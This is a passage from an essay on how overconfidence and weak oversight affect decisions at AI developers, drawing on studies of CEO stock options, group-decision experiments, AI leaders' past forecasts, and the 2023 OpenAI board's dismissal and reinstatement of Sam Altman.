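Faction can also break up outside bodies. Google once set up an ethics board of nine outsiders with no power to block anything. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, says that people campaigned against one conservative member and pressed others to resign. Half the board was gone within a week, and Google lost interest. A board with a contract and a fixed term might have survived, but a company choosing its own overseers would still be tempted to pick people nobody objects to.

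Finally, assemblies also make bad decisions. Athens had divided offices, regular elections and a court that could cancel decrees, yet it sent two fleets to Sicily and executed victorious generals. Masley adds that majorities can oppress minorities, as when a mostly Catholic town votes on whether its Muslims may build a mosque. These examples are good reasons not to let a mass vote decide when to release a model. They are weaker objections to Hall's board, which could postpone a release but not order one.

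### What a company can borrow from an assembly

The easiest safeguard for a company to copy from an assembly is a pause before an irreversible decision. A board could require two votes at least a week apart before it publishes a model's weights or signs a contract it cannot cancel. Pressure from competitors will not fade between votes the way the Athenians' anger at Mytilene did overnight, so the second vote is likely to change little unless the directors hear something new in between. They could ask the decision's strongest opponent to present the case against it.

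Any two directors could also have the right to return a question to the agenda, so that the chair cannot prevent its discussion. Directors could write down their own estimates before the chief executive speaks. This takes almost no effort, and in the earlier example with 11 members, removing the tendency to copy him raised the majority's accuracy from 62% to 75%.

The Athenian practice of holding proposers responsible is worth copying only in a milder form. Nicias resisted retreating from Sicily partly because he feared the Athenians would execute him if he did. An executive who expects to lose his job for admitting a mistake has a similar reason to persist with it. A company could instead record who made each forecast and how confident they were, and check that record before relying on that person again.

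An assembly's size and publicity are harder for a company to copy. Adding directors who read the same briefing and own the same shares brings little of the benefit that Condorcet saw in larger groups or Madison saw in a variety of interests. A regular vote on whether to remove leaders does little to check them at Meta or SpaceX, where one person controls the votes. None of these procedures gives the general public a say, and a developer can abandon any rule that it alone enforces, much as the Athenian assembly abandoned its own rules in 406 BC.

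## Statistical studies of chief executives and experiments on groups

A history of a disaster such as Challenger cannot show how often the same conduct ends well. Economists who compare hundreds of companies can estimate this better, because their data include bold decisions that succeeded. Experimenters can change one condition at a time and measure its effect. But most of these researchers studied either executives of large American companies in the 1980s and 1990s or university students, and neither group closely resembles the people who run AI developers.

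### Inferring overconfidence from stock options

The most direct way to measure overconfidence is to compare people's forecasts with what happened. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a survey in which American chief financial officers gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return, but only 33% of the ranges did. A gap that large suggests that they were too certain, even though everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return and one crash could make them all wrong.

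Chief executives seldom give researchers forecasts about their own projects, so economists have looked at what executives do with their own money. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) examined the stock options of chief executives at 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share price on the day the company granted the option. If that price was $100 and the share now trades at $167, the executive can buy it, sell it at once and keep $67. Most options last ten years, and the executive can use them after about four.

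An outside investor would usually do better to keep such an option, since it might become more valuable. A chief executive has a reason to exercise it early, because he cannot sell it or legally insure himself against a fall in the share price, and his salary and reputation already depend on the same company. If he still keeps a valuable option for years, he may believe that the share price will keep rising under his leadership.

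Malmendier and Tate looked for three signs of this belief. They called an executive a "Holder 67" if, at least twice, he had exercised none of a batch of options by its fifth year even though the share price had risen by more than 67%. A "Longholder" kept an option until its last year. A "Net Buyer" bought more of the company's shares than he sold in most of his first five years in the data.

They then tested whether these executives' investment depended more on how much cash their companies had. To see why it might, suppose that investing *I* million dollars brings back 20√*I* million. Profit is highest, at $100 million, when the company invests $100 million, the point where one more million would return exactly one million. An executive who overestimates returns by 20% would want to invest $144 million, for a profit of $96 million. In this example, overestimating returns by a fraction Δ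 reduces the profit to 100(1 − Δ²) million dollars, so a small error loses little of the profit and a 100% error loses all of it.

The overconfident executive also thinks the market undervalues his company, so he dislikes selling new shares to raise money. If the company has only 110 in cash and safe borrowing, he may invest 110 and stop. If it has 120, he will invest it all. A careful executive invests 100 in both cases.

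The table gives the results after controlling for factors including company size, investment opportunities and the executive's shareholdings. The t-statistic is each estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be about 2 or more.

| Sign of overconfidence | Executives who showed it | Extra investment per extra dollar of cash flow | t-statistic if each year is independent | t-statistic allowing for links between a company's years |
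| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder 67 | 58 of 113 | $0.23 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Longholder | 85 of 661 | $0.18 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Net Buyer | 97 of 158 | $0.42 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

All three estimates have the same sign, but only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero under the stricter test. Malmendier and Tate report that the Longholder result holds under other ways of allowing for links between years. It is also strongest, as their theory predicts, among companies that would find it hardest to invest without selling shares.

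Investment can follow cash closely without being excessive, though. An overconfident executive who is short of money may invest less than he wants and end up near the right amount. In a variant of the model, an executive who overrates his existing business more than his new projects invests too little. The study therefore supports the claim that executives' beliefs affect investment, but it does not show how much money overconfident executives wasted.

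### Acquisitions

Takeovers are a better test because share prices give an outside estimate of each deal's value. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) used 394 of the same companies and counted an executive as a Longholder only if the option was worth exercising at the start of its last year. Longholders made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years (16%), and other executives in 343 of 3,249 (11%). Longholders' odds of making an acquisition in a given year were 65% higher.

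Investors also reacted less favorably to Longholders' deals. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90% relative to the market if a Longholder ran the company and 0.12% if somebody else did. The gap grew to more than a percentage point with controls for the type of deal, the method of payment and the executive's shareholdings. By this measure, Longholders accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that the buyers' shareholders lost over the period.

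Roll's hubris hypothesis predicts this pattern, and here there is also separate evidence about what the executives believed. An executive who knowingly overpays to run a bigger company should want less of his own money in it, but the Longholders kept more in than they had to. Longholders were also more likely than others to buy companies outside their own industry, where earlier research had found that deals often destroy value. The estimate for deals within their industry was too uncertain to show a difference, but the results did not rule out that the two effects were the same size.

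The estimated losses depend on investors' reactions in the first three days, which can be wrong. An executive who understood an unusual deal better than the market did would look overconfident in those three days, even if the deal proved sound ten years later. This possibility matters more for AI developers than for manufacturers, because investors have less experience judging AI developers' plans.

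### Other reasons to keep an option

An executive might instead keep his options because he has inside information that good news is coming. If so, he should do better than if he had used the options early and put the money into an index fund. In the study of acquisitions, Holder 67 executives did about 0.5% worse on average. The investment study is less clear, because late users beat the index by 3.6 percentage points a year on average, which would be hard to attribute to chance if the 182 batches of options were independent.

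Malmendier and Tate's more persuasive test compared the Holder 67 executives who always gained by waiting to exercise their options with those who lost money at least once. The losers' investment depended on cash almost exactly as much as the whole group's did, so the result cannot have come from executives with good inside information. In the acquisition data, only the Longholders who would usually have done better to exercise their options earlier made clearly more deals, although the difference between them and the luckier Longholders could be due to chance.

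Another possibility is that bold executives have a taste for risk, and may understand the odds but mind losses less. Malmendier and Tate reply that such executives should be more willing to borrow, so their investment should depend less on cash. Investors should also welcome their takeover bids, because outside investors can spread their risks and do not share a cautious manager's fears. These arguments count against a taste for risk as the whole explanation, but an executive can have a taste for risk and also misjudge the odds.

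By 2015 the way executives handled their own options had become the most common measure of overconfidence, according to a review by Malmendier and Tate (2015). Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, list further reasons why an executive might keep options, including tax, private arrangements to limit his risk and a board that forbids him to exercise them. They checked the measure against four-hour interviews that the consulting firm ghSMART had held with more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs. Sixty-seven later ran public companies, and nine of those were Longholders.

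The nine Longholders scored lower than the others on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and keeping commitments. Psychologists have linked overconfidence to similar traits, so the finding supports the usual interpretation that Longholders are overconfident. It also raises the possibility that they are less able. When Kaplan and colleagues included both ability and option-holding in the analysis, investment still depended more on cash under Longholders. But the sample included only nine Longholders, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself.

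### Powerful executives and founders

An overconfident leader can do more damage if nobody can overrule him. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and their impact on corporate performance*, studied American companies between 1992 and 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, held several top titles or was the only manager on the board. Share returns varied more under powerful chief executives.

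More variable results can mean more great successes as well as more failures. If three people make independent estimates, each with a standard error of 10, the average has a standard error of 5.8. One person's estimate is no more biased than the average, but a company that acts on it alone will more often do far too much or far too little. This is a problem when a failure harms outsiders more than a success benefits them, as with a dangerous model release.

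Adams and colleagues could not assign founders to companies at random. Founders tend to run younger companies in less settled industries, where results would vary whoever was in charge, and statistical controls can remove only some of that difference. Brahma and Economou describe research as divided on how executive power affects corporate governance.

Founders seem to be more confident than hired executives. *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared the two groups at S&P 1500 companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors. They were also more likely to forecast earnings that turned out too high, which is better evidence of overconfidence because optimistic language may be accurate.

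Yet founder-led companies have often done well for their shareholders. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, 2009) found that they spent more on research, and that a portfolio of them would have beaten comparable investments by 8.3% a year between 1993 and 2002. But the sample includes only founders whose companies grew large and listed their shares. It leaves out founders whose confidence ruined their companies early and those whose boards replaced them.

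### Overconfidence and innovation

Some traits that lead to bad takeovers may also help a company invent things. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, applied the option measure and a press measure to American companies from 1993 to 2003. The press measure, devised by Malmendier and Tate, compares how often newspapers call an executive "confident" or "optimistic" with how often they use words such as "cautious" or "steady".

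In a 2012 paper, Hirshleifer and colleagues found that companies with overconfident leaders spent more on innovation and obtained more patents, and that other inventors cited those patents more. These companies also achieved more for a given research budget. Their share returns were more volatile, but their sales, profitability and market value were no lower. In a summary of the paper, Hirshleifer and colleagues add that these leaders took on riskier projects.

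One explanation is that a realistic executive turns down too many uncertain projects. He may fear losing his job if a project fails, although shareholders with many investments would want him to try it. Overestimating the chance of success could offset this caution. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 30% chance of returning 50. It returns 15 on average, so shareholders want it, but a manager who would lose his job after a failure may refuse unless he thinks the chance is 50%. If overconfidence raises his estimate that high, he approves a worthwhile project because of a mistaken estimate.

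Overconfident leaders did better only in innovative industries, which include AI. Bereskin and Hsu (2011), in *New Dogs New Tricks*, also report that overconfidence was associated with more and better innovation between 1993 and 2005. Guo, Huang and Lu found that companies did more research and produced more patents when more of their directors were overconfident chief executives of other companies. The samples overlap, so these studies are not fully independent.

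Patents and citations measure what a company creates and market value measures what investors gain, but none of them measures harm to people outside the company. If an overconfident leader obtains ten more patents and skips a safety test, the data will show only the patents unless the omission leads to a lawsuit or an accident. The finding is therefore a reason to expect overconfident leaders of frontier developers to build capable models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they release them safely.

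There is some evidence that a board can keep the benefits of an overconfident chief executive while reducing the harms. In *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda (2015) studied American reforms from the early 2000s that required most listed companies to have more independent directors. After the reforms, companies with overconfident chief executives invested less, took fewer risks and made better acquisitions, and their performance and market value improved. Companies that already met the new requirements did not show these changes, which suggests that the reforms caused them, rather than the stock market crash of the same period.

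This is unusually direct support for the claim that internal checks matter. It also fits Malmendier and Tate's argument that paying an executive in shares does not correct overconfidence, because he already believes he is enriching the shareholders. But the stock exchanges exempt a company from some of the main requirements if one person or group holds most of the votes for directors, as at Meta. An independent director can also do little about a founder who can replace him.

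### Entering a contest of skill

In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment on why so many new businesses fail. In each round, the members of a group decided separately whether to enter a market with room for a set number of winners. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, other entrants lost $10 each, and anyone who stayed out neither won nor lost. Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, while skill at tasks such as answering trivia questions determined it in others.

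In the market-entry experiment, the group's total profit would fall to zero if five more people entered than the market had room for. According to Innovation Growth Lab, that profit averaged $16.87 when chance set the ranking and −$1.56 when skill did, a difference of nearly two extra entrants per round. The same people faced the same prizes in both cases, so a general taste for gambling cannot explain why they entered more often when skill set the ranking.

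The effect was larger when people had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, attributes this to reference group neglect, meaning the volunteers overlooked that their competitors had also volunteered because they thought themselves skilled. An AI founder may make the same mistake if he correctly believes his team is among the best in the world but forgets that his rivals' teams are too.

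Later experiments make it harder to apply this to AI. Don Moore and colleagues found in 2007 that too many people entered a market when it looked easy, but too few when it looked hard. Training a frontier model looks hard to most people, though perhaps not to those who do it. Grieco and Hogarth argue instead that people like uncertain bets on subjects they feel competent in, and they found in their own experiment that overconfidence played no part. If they are right, correcting a founder's estimate of his chances would not necessarily stop him from entering.

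### Facts that only some members know

A group can also make an overconfident decision because it never hears the facts that would change its mind. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. The full information favoured candidate A, who had eight good points and four bad ones, while candidate B had four of each.

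In some groups everybody read everything. In others, each student learned all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones, a different two for each student. Each also learned all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. Every student therefore had reason to prefer B, although the group together knew enough to choose A. Discussion did little to correct these first impressions. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose A, compared with 83% of the groups in which everybody had read everything.

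Simple probability explains part of this. Suppose each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that only one student knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to argue for the choice they favored before the discussion, and they trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all of it. The experimenters had arranged the facts to mislead, so the figure does not estimate how often real committees go wrong. A group loses nothing by ignoring facts that only one member knows if they support the same choice as the facts everyone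 knows.

Professionals can also neglect information that only one member of a group has. In 1998 James Larson and colleagues gave teams of a doctor, an intern and a medical student partly different information about the same case. The teams talked more about what all three knew than about what only one of them knew, and they diagnosed less accurately when the answer depended on the latter.

Similarly, when an AI developer decides whether to release a model, the directors may all have read that it performs well, while one engineer knows that it behaved strangely in a test. The problem is probably worse in a company than in the experiments, where nobody had a reason to hide anything. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch may not want the engineer's result raised at the meeting. Making a named person responsible for each piece of evidence in advance, and asking that person to report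 it before anyone recommends a decision, should help more when people forget to mention evidence than when they hide it.

### Real dissenters and appointed critics

Organisations that worry about false agreement often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that this would work as well as real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one person really disagreed with groups in which one person was assigned to disagree. Real dissent led people to think of more and better solutions. In a related experiment, the appointed critic sometimes led people to think up further arguments for what they already believed.

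A sincere opponent may be more effective because the others cannot dismiss the objections as a performance, and perhaps also because they feel less virtuous for having listened. However, the experimenters measured ideas and solutions rather than decisions, which matter more to a company, and a group could think of more options but still choose the worst one.

In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies into groups of three and let each group choose further reading about a decision. Groups whose members all agreed at the start mostly chose articles that supported their view. Including someone who really disagreed reduced this bias more than telling a member to play devil's advocate.

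An appointed critic can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 analysis of earlier experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that relied on expert advice alone. A sensible board would look for a real opponent first and appoint a devil's advocate only if it cannot find one. If it cannot find anyone who opposes a very risky release, it should ask whether the people who objected have left or stopped speaking up.

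### How far the findings apply to AI executives

The companies in Malmendier and Tate's data were large and established, and nearly half were manufacturers. The sample excluded companies that had recently gone public, a group that now includes Anthropic and SpaceX. Most of the executives studied had risen through an organisation that somebody else built, whereas the leaders of AI developers are more often founders and make larger commitments.

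The option measure would probably not work on these founders. Musk and Zuckerberg would lose control if they sold too many shares, and co-founders who have just taken a company public usually have to wait before they can sell. An economist could not tell whether they kept their stakes because they were confident or because they wanted to stay in charge.

The experiments differ from boardrooms in other ways. A student who enters a trivia contest risks $10 and a little embarrassment, and strangers who meet for an hour have no careers at stake. Executives have more experience, which may improve their judgement, but they also depend on each other more and seldom get prompt feedback on their largest decisions. The findings about mechanisms transfer best. Facts that only one person knows will probably come up less often than shared facts in board meetings too, but nobody can apply the laboratory's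 factor of eight to OpenAI.

### The forecasting record of AI leaders

The evidence about founders gives some reason to expect overconfidence at AI developers, but checking the leaders' own forecasts is a better test. The table covers the heads of the five main developers and includes at most two forecasts from each. Each forecast had to be public, concern what AI would do or how many people would use it, and have a deadline no later than March 2026. If a statement gave several dates, only the earliest counts. An outcome counts as "sooner" if it came more than a year before the deadline.

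| Leader and date | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Miss |
| Altman, March 2021 | Within five years, programs that read legal documents and give medical advice | Sooner: people were using chatbots for both by 2023 |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Miss |
| Amodei, November 2024 | A score of about 90% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, in about a year | Miss: the best score was about 80% |
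| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025, AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | Unclear: no agreed measure |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | In 2025, AI able to work as a mid-level engineer | Unclear: no agreed test |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Drugs designed by his company Isomorphic Labs in clinical trials by the end of the year | Miss: he later moved the date to the end of 2026 |
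| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | In 2025, an AI assistant that reaches more than a billion people | Hit: Meta claimed a billion monthly users in May |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Miss across the industry, though he later said it was true of many teams at Anthropic |

Of the nine forecasts, one was right, one came true sooner than predicted, five were wrong and two cannot be settled. The five wrong forecasts all set dates that were too early. Their errors ranged from small, such as a score of 80% instead of 90%, to large, such as a claim about AI vastly smarter than humans. A few of the leaders also hedged. Hassabis said "hopefully", and Amodei said of his SWE-bench figure that he did not really know.

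Whether two right out of seven is a poor record depends on how sure the leaders were. If each forecast had a 70% chance of coming true, two or fewer would come true only about 3% of the time. With a 50% chance each, that would happen about 23% of the time, which is unremarkable. None of the leaders gave a probability, so readers must guess what "probably" or "I expect" meant.

The seven forecasts are also not independent. Musk made much the same claim twice, and both of Amodei's misses concern how fast AI would learn to program. Counting each person's clear forecasts as one leaves two right and three wrong. If each had a 70% chance of being right, a result at least that bad would happen 16% of the time.

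The choice of forecasts is a bigger problem. The rule limits who and what can appear in the table, but each leader has said a great deal in public, and people mostly remember the boldest claims. A dull forecast that came true attracts no headlines, and neither does a leader's failure to predict a success. For example, OpenAI presented ChatGPT in November 2022 as a modest research preview, and its popularity surprised the company. An observer who also counted such failures might find too little confidence as well as too much.

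Public forecasts may also differ from what the leaders believe. A chief executive who is raising money or hiring researchers gains from sounding certain and loses little if the date slips. Musk might privately expect a delay each time he names a date, in which case the problem would be honesty or incentives rather than overconfidence.

Most of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, but overreach depends more on what a company can safely control. A leader who expects powerful models too soon might even prepare safeguards early. Overestimating how quickly researchers can make such models safe would be more dangerous. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. The deadline has not passed, so it is too early to count the goal as missed.

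A better test would use probability forecasts that leaders made privately before they knew which projects would go ahead. A researcher would need about 35 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between people who say 70% and are right 70% of the time and people who say 70% and are right half the time. A developer could collect that many in a year or two by asking its executives to record their estimates before each release and large training run.

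## OpenAI's attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had agreed to leave the board. Because Elon Musk later sued the company, several of the people involved have described these events under oath. They largely agree about what happened and in what order but dispute how honest Altman had been.

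### The founders' dispute over control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. By 2017 its founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. They discussed setting up a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Musk told the court that he had been defending OpenAI's original safety mission.

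An email from September 2017 supports Altman on the question of control. In it, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, warned Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. The founders rejected Musk's terms, and he left the board in February 2018, publicly citing a conflict with Tesla's work on AI.

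In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns. A handful of directors on the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Investors got no seats on that board. By 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers.

### What the directors knew

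At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, which reduced the board to six and the required majority to four. Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, so the other four directors all had to agree: Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Under the bylaws, a majority could act in writing, without a meeting or warning to the other directors.

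In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited because it did not seem feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had also discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

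Toner also claimed that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to be so popular, so Altman may not have thought the board needed to know in advance. This would not explain her other claims, which Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* describes. She said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes and never told it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has described his ownership of the fund as temporary and ended it in 2024.

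In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that criticised the hype around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot. Altman objected to the paper. He allegedly met directors one at a time to get her removed and played their statements off against each other, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was to strengthen OpenAI*. Sutskever partly confirmed this account in testimony. He said he thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and had at one point supported her removal. A few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

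By then Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman. He testified that the independent directors had asked him for it, probably through D'Angelo. He sent it to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner by disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman, which may be why later reports mention about 70 pages.

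Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever checked little of what she told him. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, without asking Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he replied it had not occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but did not know whether they had. Sutskever said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

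Cyert and March's coalition theory would predict some of what Sutskever called lying from an executive trying to keep rival groups satisfied. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how he would run the company. According to the memo, Dario Amodei had years earlier wanted to take charge of all research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor rejected his conditions. Altman may have been avoiding a quarrel rather than planning to deceive anyone. But whatever his motive, a board can't oversee a chief executive if it doesn't know what he has promised to whom.

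### Five days in November

The directors told Altman of their decision on a video call on Friday 17 November, minutes before they announced it. Publicly, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with them, Fortune (2023) reported, but they gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company that day. Microsoft learned of the decision at the last minute, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*.

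After the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This position was defensible in principle for directors of a nonprofit, but it was unlikely to win over the executives whose help the board needed to keep the company running.

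That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy about it, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He recalled that Toner was the most supportive. He said Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly.

Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but as interim chief executive she tried to rehire him. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who came. In the end 745 of about 770 employees (97%), including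 Murati and Sutskever, signed the letter.

The dismissal also endangered a planned share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would have let employees sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Suppose an employee expected to sell $1 million of shares if Altman returned, but saw only a 20% chance of the sale going ahead if he did not. His return would have raised her expected proceeds by $800,000, even if she thought the board was right about him. Microsoft's offer also let her threaten to resign with little fear of losing her income.

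Money may not have been the main reason employees signed. Toner said staff thought the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned with a new board, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, a commentary on her 2024 interview. Many employees may also have admired Altman or distrusted directors who would not explain themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever testified he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition, he denied having worried about his shares.

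The directors gave in on Tuesday 21 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley agreed to leave the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of the events. Toner later accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her, according to Robison (2023) in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam*. The share sale went ahead after Altman's return.

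### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it (OpenAI, 2023). The firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

WilmerHale found that the previous board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, and that the directors' announcement accurately described their reasons. According to its review, the directors believed that removing him would reduce internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. They acted quickly and did not conduct a full inquiry, notify key stakeholders or let Altman respond to their concerns. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal was within the board's broad discretion but that Altman's conduct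 "did not mandate removal".

The conclusion that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to dismiss him leaves open whether the directors were right to do so, since a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The finding that the directors described their reasons accurately does not establish that Altman had misled them, because it could mean only that they sincerely believed he had.

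WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. This finding could be reconciled with Toner's complaint about inaccurate safety information if the directors did not think a particular product was dangerous but had stopped believing what Altman told them about safety and other matters. Toner gave roughly that explanation in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, saying that the directors were not getting the information they needed to do their job and could not do it without trusting the chief executive.

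According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), OpenAI released only the summary, but Taylor told reporters that the review had found the previous board acted in good faith. Techzine, citing The New Yorker, reports that WilmerHale produced no written report for release and that six people involved thought the investigation seemed designed to limit transparency. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had to leave would have undone that deal. Sutskever, who lost his board seat under the same deal, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

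### The New Yorker investigation and the trial

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, based on interviews with more than 100 people and on internal documents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors had seen the memos as proof that nobody should trust Altman with the future of humanity.

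In the most specific allegation about Altman's dealings with the board, Farrow wrote that in late 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. If this is accurate, at least one director had found one of Altman's statements to be false a year before the vote.

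Other allegations concerned broken promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to the team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Techzine reported that four employees told The New Yorker the team received 1% to 2%. Such a large shortfall would be consistent with leaders promising the same resources to several groups, but it does not show that anyone meant to deceive the team when making the promise.

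The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman told the magazine his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety work. He said some people want a leader who is certain and never changes course, but that his field changes too quickly for that. This reasonably answers the complaint that he changed his policies, but not the complaint that he made false statements about whether a safety panel had approved something.

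Altman's accusers Amodei, Sutskever and Murati now run their own AI companies, which gives them an interest in damaging him. But Amodei and Sutskever wrote down their complaints while they worked at OpenAI. Sutskever also testified that he still owned shares in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so criticizing Altman in the lawsuit went against his financial interest.

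Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to its oversight, rather than over any single event, Fortune reported. Murati said that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

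Murati also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety review by the internal board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

This appears to be the same incident that Sutskever described in his memo, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati about the safety board. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he knew about it only from Murati and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. Murati's testimony gives the allegation a first-hand witness, whereas previously only Sutskever had described it under oath. It does not prove that Altman lied, since he might have misunderstood the lawyers. Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman allegedly misreported, would be the best person to say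 what the lawyers had told Altman.

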